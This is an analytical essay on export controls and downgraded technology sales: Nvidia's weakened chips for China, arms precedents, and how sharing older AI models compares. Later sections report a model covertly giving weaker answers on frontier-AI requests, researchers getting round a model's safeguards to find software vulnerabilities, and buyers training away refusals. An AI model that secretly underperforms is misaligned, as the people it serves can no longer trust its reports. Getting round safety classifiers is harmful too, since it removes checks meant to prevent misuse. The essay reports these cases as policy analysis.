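Many of the countries that wanted the F-16 in the early 1980s could not realistically have designed a fighter themselves. Jordan and Venezuela either waited for Washington to change its mind or looked for another seller. A refusal can push a state to build its own only if it already has engineers, factories and money, so Taiwan and South Korea are poor guides to how most buyers would behave, though better guides to how China would.

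Israel's Lavi fighter shows that the bias can also hide evidence that imports discourage buyers from building their own weapons. The United States had paid for much of the Lavi's development, and a prototype flew in 1986. American officials then argued that Israel could buy F-16s for less, and in 1987 the Israeli cabinet cancelled the project by a single vote. This supports the lesson from Taiwan, although Washington had unusual influence because of its funding. After the cancellation, Israeli engineers used some of what they had learned to help China with the J-10.

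### Would these states have built anyway?

The dates in the table suggest that refusals rarely started a programme. The second column gives the first substantial work on each type of product, and the third gives the refusal or restricted offer.

| Buyer | Domestic work under way | Refusal or limited offer | Domestic product in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1980 | 1982 | 1992 |
| Japan | Mid-1980s | 1989 | 2000 |
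| South Korea | 2001 | 2015 | 2026 |
| China | 1960s | 1996 | 2007 |
| India | 1986 | 1987 | 1991 |

Taiwan is the most likely exception, even though its president ordered work on a fighter two years before Washington's decision. The air force thought the fighter so risky that it gave a simple attack aircraft higher priority. An American offer of F-16s in 1982 might well have ended the project, since Taiwan sharply cut its order for the fighter when the United States did offer F-16s ten years later. But the United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, so Taiwan might have kept a small design team even with F-16s on the way.

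In Japan and South Korea, the refusals mainly changed what engineers worked on, making the withheld technologies research priorities. Japan would have developed a fighter with or without the American flight-control code, but being refused the code gave it more reason to write its own. South Korea had already secured an estimated 87% of the technologies it needed by 2015, and the refusal made it concentrate on some of the rest.

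India's case is closer. A national aerospace laboratory was working on a parallel computer in 1986, before Washington settled on the smaller Cray, but India had already spent years struggling to buy a supercomputer, which clearly encouraged the domestic work. Selling India the X-MP/24 would have solved the forecasters' immediate problem, but India would still have had to ask Washington for the next machine.

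China would almost certainly have built its own fighters whatever Russia sold it. It had wanted a self-sufficient arms industry since its first five-year plan in the 1950s, and it pursued that aim with Moscow's help, with no outside help, and after Moscow resumed sales. A more generous licence that included the engine might have delayed the breach of contract, because China would have had less to gain from breaking it, but the licence would also have given Chinese engineers the knowledge they lacked most.

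## Did Nvidia's weaker chips keep China buying American?

Chinese companies bought Nvidia's weakened chips in large numbers from late 2022 until April 2025, when the United States stopped the sales. The United States allowed sales again three months later, but the Chinese government then began telling companies not to buy the chips. It continued to limit imports in 2026, even after the United States offered a chip that calculates almost seven times as fast. But the companies still want Nvidia's products, including some weak ones.

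Nvidia's sales of weaker chips to China are the closest precedent for offering a rival an older AI model. The seller and the buyer would be the same two countries, and American officials said openly they were keeping better chips. Unlike most buyers of downgraded weapons, China also had companies that could make a substitute.

### How Nvidia fitted its chips to the rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that both calculated at or above a set speed and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used AI chip, met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it slowed the newer H100's links in the same way to make the H800.

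Slower links make training harder, because developers split a large model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers can reduce this traffic or schedule it while the chips are calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. Working around the slower links took some effort and computing power, but V3 still performed about as well as the best American models of a few months earlier.

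In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the threshold for links and adopted a stricter measure of computing power called total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of binary digits (bits) in each number it works on. Many chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so they get the same score at either length.

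Nvidia responded with the H20, a version of the H100 with most of its calculating power disabled. Using 16-bit numbers, the two chips compare as follows:

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

The H20 therefore has 15% of the H100's TPP. The 2023 rule also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. To avoid the licence requirement, a chip like the H20 needed a TPP below 2,400 and a density below 3.2. The H20's TPP is just over 1% below the limit, and its density is about 2.9.

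| Chip | Sold to China from | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Before the controls | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 2022 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | Never freely | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 2023 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 2024 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
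| H200 | 2026 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 | 900 |

Nvidia restored to the H20 the fast links it had removed from the H800, because the new rule no longer counted them, and gave it faster memory than the H100. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, had warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a threshold to let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the H20 remained legal for another 16 months.

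### Why the H20 suits running models better than training them

A model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads all of the model's weights from memory and performs about two operations per weight. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read its memory, often limits how fast the model generates tokens.

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, occupies 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, or all the weights about 57 times. When serving a single user, it has to read them once for each token, so it can write at most about 57 tokens a second. An H100 can write about 48. The H20's disabled circuits don't slow it down here, because the calculations for 57 tokens a second need less than a tenth of its remaining computing power.

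The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many people at once. A chip can read the weights once and use them for every user, so more users mean more calculation for the same amount of reading. In this example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. In real services, the chip must also keep a record of each conversation in memory, which favours the H20 when conversations are long.

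In training, a chip processes huge numbers of tokens together, so its calculating power matters most. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token. Suppose a developer trains the same model on 15 trillion tokens, using 10,000 chips that each achieve 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed. This takes about 18 days with H100s and about four months with H20s. To finish in 18 days with H20s, the developer would need nearly seven times as many chips.

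The difference between running AI models and training them has become less clear since the H20 went on sale. Developers now train models to reason partly by having them write long answers to difficult problems and rewarding the correct ones. The H20 is well suited to generating those answers, so a rule based on computing power alone limited its use in traditional training much more than in this newer method.

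### How China stopped buying the H20

Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong rose from $10.3 billion to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, the first year the H20 was on sale. These figures include other products, such as gaming cards, but the H20 probably accounted for most of the increase. In the spring of 2024 Nvidia reportedly cut the H20's price below that of Huawei's Ascend 910B, which suggests that some customers saw the two chips as alternatives. Demand for the H20 then surged in early 2025, after DeepSeek released a reasoning model that many Chinese companies wanted to run.

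On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July, after lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the reversal on television the next day. He said the United States was withholding its three best chips from China and selling it the fourth-best, the H20. The aim, he said, was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Saying so publicly gave China a strong reason to avoid becoming dependent on it.

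Some American legislators had proposed requiring chips to report their location, and at the end of July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a way to track or disable it remotely. Nvidia denied that it did. Chinese officials then discouraged companies in China from ordering the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported in August that some senior officials found Lutnick's remarks insulting. In September the regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying another weakened Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D.

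The table gives Nvidia's H20 sales before and after the ban.

| Nvidia's financial quarter | What the governments allowed | H20 sales |
|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | Sales without a licence until 9 April | $4.6 billion |
| May–July 2025 | Licence required, with a promise of licences in July | None to China |
| August–October 2025 | American licences, but Chinese pressure not to buy | About $50 million |

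Sales in the last of these quarters were about 1% of those in the first. The H20 did not change between March and October, so its technical weakness alone cannot explain the collapse. The chip was ageing and Chinese chips had improved, but customers rarely abandon a product this completely within six months for technical reasons.

The anger over Lutnick's remarks was probably real, but it also suited a policy that Beijing already favoured. China wanted customers for its own chipmakers, and by 2025 they had a plausible alternative to the H20. By outside estimates, Huawei's Ascend 910C had about five times the H20's computing power, although its memory was slower and its software harder to use. Later that year the government reportedly banned foreign AI chips from new data centres built with state money, a rule that Lutnick's remarks are unlikely to explain.

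### The H200

The H200, which President Trump cleared for sale to China in December 2025, was a much better offer than the H20. It can calculate as fast as the H100 and has faster memory than either the H20 or the H100. The January 2026 rules let officials consider export applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The limits also let AMD apply to sell its MI325X, whose TPP is about 20,900.

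American companies wanted to sell far more than the government approved. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) describes a House Foreign Affairs Committee report on 21 licence applications. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to companies with Chinese ties. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, or about a quarter. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon has linked all of these companies to the Chinese military.

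Approval led to few deliveries. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026) and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing was not responsible for all of the delay, because the American review had taken more than half a year.

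By the summer, though, Beijing's limits were tighter than Washington's. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a July report that Chinese officials might let companies import fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. The officials wanted companies to use them for training and to prefer Chinese chips for inference (running models). Several large internet companies each received about 10,000. James (2026) adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that companies had to keep most of their licensed chips outside mainland China.

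Beijing appears to decide what to import based on what Chinese industry can make. Chinese chips can run models reasonably well, so Beijing reserved that work for them. They are worse at training the largest models, so it let in some H200s for training. Companies must keep the rest abroad, where they can use the computing power without taking up space in Chinese data centres that Huawei might fill.

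Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Colette Kress, who was briefly Nvidia's acting chief executive, announced the figure in November and said the company had stopped shipping the chips. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

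Huang had resigned days before the halt over personal relationships, including one with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia created a board committee to oversee export controls and national security on the day of Kress's announcement. Nvidia may have halted sales to avoid further political trouble, or because it saw little point in shipping chips that Beijing would not admit. Washington had not withdrawn the licences, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions.

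Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, several times the licensed sales that Nvidia reported. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or the sources may have been wrong about the number. If the number is even roughly right, Beijing was holding back many more chips than it had let in.

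None of Nvidia's special chips for China stayed on sale for long. The A800 lasted about 11 months, the H800 about seven, and the H20 little more than a year before its first interruption. Nvidia stopped H200 deliveries after only about four months. A data centre takes a year or more to build and may use its chips for five, so a Chinese company planning one around American chips could not count on buying more of the same kind. In the build-or-buy example, a buyer should start its own programme even if the risk of losing supply is far lower than this record implies.

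### Smuggling and rented chips

Chinese developers could also get American chips that the United States had refused to sell them. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang, by then back as chief executive, said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also said Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Smuggled chips are expensive. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let Nvidia sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers paying such prices clearly want the chips and cannot easily get enough of them.

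Renting chips abroad is often easier than smuggling them into China. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, cited reports that Chinese developers use the internet to access advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Because the chips never enter China, rules on shipping did not necessarily stop this. On 15 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

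The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect after 90 days and applies to data centres that provide these companies with significant computing power. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also extends licence requirements to five more countries. It is too early to know how well the rule works.

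Smuggling and renting of stronger chips make it harder to judge whether Chinese developers were satisfied with the weaker ones. A company that ordered H20s for its Chinese data centres may have been training its best models on Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Unlike Egypt, which could not rent better Soviet tanks, a Chinese developer could use weak chips for some jobs and rent strong ones for others, which may have made the downgrade easier to accept.

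### How fast Chinese chipmakers grew

Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (Associated Press, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). In May 2025 he put its share at about 50%. The research firm IDC put it at 34% for the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The approximate unit numbers below for the smaller companies are based on IDC's figures.

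| Company | Share of chips shipped in China, January–June 2026 | Chips shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | About 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | About 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | About 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | About 60,000 |

Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from the same period of 2025, which means it had shipped about 1.2 million chips then. Chinese companies had stockpiled some of those chips because they expected the United States to restrict the H20. Huawei's shipments rose by up to 270,000 from just over 300,000. That made up for about half of Nvidia's decline, and other Chinese companies made up for much of the rest.

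These numbers count every chip equally, although an H200 can do nearly seven times as many calculations as an H20. IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's share, or whether it included advanced Blackwell chips, as 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out. Few of Nvidia's 678,000 chips can have been H200s if exports were still minimal in July. Huang has sometimes said that Nvidia's share of the AI data-centre chip market is practically zero, which might be true of its officially permitted chips but not of everything IDC counted.

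Huawei disagrees with IDC in the other direction. Eric Xu, one of its leaders, said in September that its Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The company admits, however, that good data on Nvidia's share is hard to collect. Huawei may have counted sales by value instead of units, or used data from more recent months. Either way, Nvidia no longer dominates the Chinese market.

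Estimates of how many chips Huawei makes differ even more. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, but IDC's figures imply that it shipped more than that in the first six months. Huawei may have been using up a large stock of unfinished chips that it had obtained through an intermediary from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. If so, Huawei shipped more chips in 2025 than Chinese factories could make, and the growth in 2026 is a better sign of their progress.

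Cambricon grew fastest. Its revenue rose more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, to 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million), although it had started from almost nothing. Much of that increase came before the H20 ban could have affected orders. Cambricon's revenue was already close to a billion yuan in the last quarter of 2024, when Nvidia was still selling the H20 without a licence.

*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that domestic chips had more than half of the Chinese market by July, but that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. One reason for Nvidia's lead is that developers have spent nearly two decades writing programs for CUDA, its system for programming its chips, and those programs need substantial work to run well on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei's chips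 in 2025, could not get the training to run reliably even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

CUDA also works on the H20, so selling weak hardware preserved Nvidia's strongest advantage. This was the sensible part of Lutnick's argument. A developer who learns on an H20 writes programs that will run on an H200, and has little reason to learn Huawei's system. Huawei has responded by making its own software open source, so that other companies can fix and extend it. Each Chinese company that moves its services to Ascend also does some of the work of switching, which it will not have to repeat if Nvidia returns.

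### What economists have found about export controls

Economists have mostly studied American restrictions on named Chinese companies, which let them compare those companies with similar unrestricted ones. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, 2024) used patent records to follow Chinese companies sanctioned by the United States. These companies then produced fewer and lower-quality patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. China's nuclear programme suffered a similar setback when its Soviet advisers left.

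*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) looked at the sellers instead. It compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other suppliers. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover, and they lost a combined $130 billion in stock-market value. Their profits and employment also fell, and they didn't replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

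Neither result settles whether chip controls helped or hurt Chinese chipmaking as a whole. A sanctioned company loses foreign partners, but Cambricon's sales can grow because its customers can no longer buy from Nvidia. Comparing sanctioned companies with others can miss this growth in sales, or even make it look like harm to the sanctioned companies. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in chipmaking, because much of the important knowledge is about how to produce fewer defective chips. A rule such as the 2023 limit on TPP affected every Chinese buyer at once, so economists have no unaffected group for comparison.

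American companies' lost revenue supports part of Nvidia's case for selling to China, because chip companies pay for research out of their profits. The argument is weaker for Nvidia now than it would have been a few years ago. Customers elsewhere have been buying almost everything Nvidia can make, so losing China has not left it short of money for research.

### Would more sales weaken Huawei?

Huang has argued for years that Nvidia should compete in China. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reports. He reasons that every chip Nvidia sells there deprives Huawei of an order and of the customer feedback and programmers that come with it. The discount on the H20 in 2024 suggests that Nvidia and Huawei really were competing.

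In late 2026 Huawei was mainly short of chips, whereas the argument requires it to be short of customers. H200 servers had tripled in price on the unofficial market, which would not have happened if Chinese companies could have bought enough of Huawei's Ascend chips. Separate American-led controls prevent SMIC, Huawei's manufacturing partner, from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, and fast memory is also scarce. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, another 100,000 H200s would mainly add to China's total computing power.

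That could change if Chinese factories expand and Huawei starts to run short of orders. American sales would then hurt Huawei more, but Beijing would need the chips less and have more reason to block them. Beijing has already asked companies to favour Chinese chips for inference.

China also wanted its own chips before the American controls. It set up a national fund to invest in the chip industry in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for self-sufficiency. Cambricon was founded in 2016, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chips for data centres in 2019, three years before the United States restricted AI chips. The fund raised a further 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024, while Nvidia was selling the H20 freely.

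The controls still made a difference. Before 2022, China's large internet companies had little commercial reason to buy domestic AI chips, since Nvidia's were better and easy to get. Government money can pay for a chip's design, but a chipmaker also needs demanding customers who will report faults and adapt their software. The controls gave the internet companies a reason to do this. Without the controls, China would probably still have had a chip programme, but with a smaller market share and much less help from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

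### The effects of the weaker chips, the bans and the reversals

For most of the period from late 2022 to April 2025, Chinese companies could buy some weakened version of Nvidia's chips, and they bought many. The government kept funding domestic chipmakers throughout, so the weaker chips did not satisfy China in the sense used here, although they probably won some orders that would otherwise have gone to Huawei. They also helped Chinese AI developers catch up, and DeepSeek's use of the H800 is the clearest example.

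The effects of the bans are harder to isolate because Washington restricted Nvidia's best chips and chipmaking machines at about the same time. The chip restrictions sent customers to Huawei, while the machine restrictions limited what Huawei could make for them. The H20 ban of April 2025 lasted only three months, which is too short to build a factory and barely long enough to make a chip, so it probably mainly affected what Chinese officials and companies expected Washington to do next.

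Sales did not return to their earlier level after the July reversal, which is the best evidence that a buyer's response depends on more than the product. Since March, the United States had shown that it could stop supply without notice, Lutnick had described the purpose of the sales, American legislators had discussed tracking devices, and Huawei's chips had improved. The sales figures alone are not enough to determine how much each mattered. But Lutnick's remarks were probably not the main reason sales did not recover, because Beijing was still limiting imports a year later, when it had less recent cause for offence and was being offered a better chip.

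Offering China a more capable chip did increase its imports, but it did not lead China to scale back its own chip programme. China bought $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips in one quarter of 2026, compared with about $50 million of H20s in the same quarter of 2025. It used the H200 to fill a gap in training while continuing to protect its own chipmakers, much as it had bought Su-30 fighters while Shenyang developed the J-11B.

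Chinese companies have been surprisingly eager to buy a much weaker product, the RTX PRO 5500. This graphics card for powerful desktop computers falls below the American limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of them for over $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). 권 (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, puts all Chinese orders above 6 million, at least twice what Nvidia can supply to the whole world next year. Buyers want the cards mostly for inference.

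The orders probably overstate demand. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia may fill only 5–10% of them, and customers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. Still, demand has risen sharply since 2025, when Chinese companies avoided the RTX 6000D, a card with similar performance, because they thought it cost too much for what it could do. After Nvidia stopped making the card, its price in China doubled as computing power became scarcer.

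A buyer can therefore become more willing to accept a weak product within a year, even if the product stays the same, because the alternatives have gotten worse. But Chinese companies cannot make this choice alone. Nvidia plans to begin commercial deliveries of the RTX PRO 5500 in early 2027, and the card would do work that Beijing wants to reserve for Chinese chips.

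## How does sharing an AI model differ from selling a tank or a chip?

Sharing an older AI model could give a rival much more than a sale of tanks or chips does, or much less, depending on how the model is shared. When Nvidia sells a Chinese company 10,000 chips, the company gets only that many, and Nvidia can decide whether to sell it more. A rival with one copy of a model's weights could run the model on every suitable chip it owned, and the developer could never get the copy back. If the rival had only API access, it would have no copy, and the developer could end the service within minutes.

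### Copying, improving and keeping the weights

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models. The larger has 117 billion weights and runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China*. Copying 80 gigabytes over a one-gigabit office connection takes about 11 minutes and costs almost nothing, whereas the Chinese manufacturer Shenyang took more than a decade to go from building Russian fighters under licence to producing its own version, the J-11B.

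Buyers can also train the model further on their own data to add a language or a specialist subject, usually for a small fraction of the cost of the original training. They can then copy the improved model to every machine, whereas an army that wants better armour on 1,000 tanks has to refit each one.

Without the training data and code, the buyer may still struggle to make the next model, as China struggled to make jet engines. But a buyer that couldn't make engines had to keep ordering more as they wore out, whereas a model's weights last indefinitely.

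This permanence makes weights more attractive to a buyer than almost any weapon, because nobody can cut off a model that the buyer already holds. A seller that wants leverage gives it up with the first delivery. The seller also cannot recall the model if someone discovers a year later that it can help with something dangerous.

### How quickly a model ages

Armies can use a tank for decades, but AI models fall behind much sooner. On 8 June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most capable model Anthropic offered to the public. The next day, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and began using Opus 4.8 to answer the requests it did not want Fable 5 to answer.

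AI models age quickly, so a seller gives up little by sharing an older one, and the harm is limited if the offer proves unwise. For the same reason, a single delivery will not satisfy a rival for long. The seller would have to supply a newer model every few months, and each time it could delay, add conditions or refuse. A buyer that holds the weights can therefore keep its current model but still risks being cut off from the next. A government that relied on these deliveries would be unwise to disband its own AI laboratories, since it could fall a generation behind before it had rebuilt them.

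### Help with building the next model

Unlike tanks, AI models can already do some of the work of building other models. In Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, the payments company Stripe reported that the model converted a 50-million-line program in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, spent over a week on a genomics project with little human guidance, designing and training a machine-learning model that outperformed a recently published one 100 times larger.

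These examples come from a seller and involve a frontier model, so an older one would do less. Still, this difference clearly makes catch-up more likely. Even a buyer that learned nothing from the model's weights could use it to write training software, run experiments and find faults. How much this helped would depend on what the buyer's engineers already used.

### Ways to make a model weaker

A developer can offer an earlier or smaller model, block certain subjects, limit use, or send some requests to a weaker model. Most of these methods work only if the developer keeps the weights.

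| Method | With API access | If the buyer holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | Works | Works until the buyer improves the model |
| Smaller version | Works | Works until the buyer improves the model |
| Blocked subjects | Works, though users find some ways round it | The buyer can train away refusals and leave out separate filters |
| Usage limits | Works | Only the buyer's chips limit use |
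| Routing to a weaker model | Works, though users find some ways round it | The buyer can send every request to the stronger model |

A smaller version has fewer weights, so it costs less to run and is usually less capable. The smaller of OpenAI's two 2025 models has 21 billion weights and can run on a laptop. But size is a poor measure of ability. In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A rule that limited the size of exported models would encourage developers to design around it, as Nvidia did with the limits on chips.

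To block a subject, a developer can train the model to refuse or add a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests. If Fable 5's classifiers detect a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5, which the company reserved for a few trusted organizations. IBM made its slow printer in a similar way, by adding something to the faster one to hold it back.

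Routing is a much more precise downgrade than a missing radar or a slower chip. A bank or a carmaker would rarely notice it, but a rival's armed forces would lose the help with cyberattacks that they might want most. They would therefore have good reason to keep asking for a domestic model, and they would also try to get round the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a method that unlocked everything, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and a hostile intelligence service could spend far longer trying.

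The model's owner can also adjust the downgrade after the sale. Anthropic started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, then spent several weeks rewriting its rules to allow more harmless questions. It could tighten them just as easily. The Soviet Union had a cruder form of this control over its clients' tanks because it chose which ammunition to send.

Usage limits have so far mostly reflected a shortage of computing power. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its ordinary subscriptions only for a short period and planned to charge separately after that. A government could use such limits to let a rival's hospitals and schools use a model while preventing the rival's AI laboratories from running millions of tasks a day. The limits would work only if the model's owner could tell who was using each account.

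One of Fable 5's restrictions was originally invisible to users. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model deliberately gave weaker answers when it detected requests about building frontier AI, such as the systems used to train large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics found the policy in the model's 319-page documentation within hours, and the company apologized and promised to make the restriction visible.

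Critics could discover this hidden downgrade quickly because Anthropic had disclosed it. Iraq learned how weak its tank ammunition was by fighting the United States. An API customer might never learn that its answers were worse than someone else's, because the owner can change the model's answers at any time, for one customer or one subject. A rival would have to consider this possibility even if the owner was honest. It would also know that the owner could read its questions. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to look for misuse. Chinese officials who suspected that the H20 contained a tracking device would probably be at least as worried about that.

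### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. A US official told Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department.

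Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. Officials had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese companies. The article calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world and models that had faced no export controls.

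Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order denied foreigners help they could already get from China. The Star reported that Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, later defended the curbs as a way to keep infrastructure safe.

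Access returned in stages, so for a time foreigners could use only the restricted version of a model that some Americans had in full. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. Four days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that he also confirmed the change publicly. Fable 5, the restricted version, became available worldwide again on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about Mythos 5 for its international partners.

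Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted more harmless programming work. In addition, the company made four commitments to the US government:

- to let officials test important new models and their safeguards before release
- to report serious misuse and ways round the safeguards quickly
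- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a common standard for the industry

Anthropic described these partly as a continuation of existing work, so it is unclear how many the government had demanded. None of them included an assurance to foreign customers that the same thing would not happen again.

The order preserved American control, but customers kept only the answers they had already received, whereas a chip buyer keeps any chips already delivered. API access is therefore safer for the seller than sharing the model's weights, but it is a worse foundation for the buyer's industry.

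The order did not affect any of Anthropic's other models, and officials would probably always worry most about the newest, so a service limited to the previous generation might suffer fewer sudden interruptions in normal times. In a crisis over Taiwan, however, an American government would have a much better reason to cut off China than it had in June, and a similar letter could stop an older model just as quickly.

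The order is poor direct evidence about China, because Anthropic does not sell its models there, but it did affect how other countries viewed American AI. Axios reports that the European Union stressed "digital sovereignty" afterwards. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, expected much of the world to favour Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, had surged by late June. But customers were also trying to save money, so the order may not have been the main cause.

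### What Chinese developers built on Llama

American companies have in effect already shared models with China by publishing weights that anyone can download. Meta has done this with several generations of its Llama models since 2023. Meta asked China for nothing in return, so these releases are not evidence of whether Beijing would keep a bargain, but they are the closest available test of what Chinese developers would do with an older American model.

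Many Chinese developers built on Llama. Some trained it further to improve its Chinese. Others, including the Beijing start-up 01.AI, borrowed its design but trained their own weights. DeepSeek did the same for its first language model, which largely followed Llama's design. In January 2025 DeepSeek improved two Llama models by retraining them on answers from its R1 reasoning model, and published the results.

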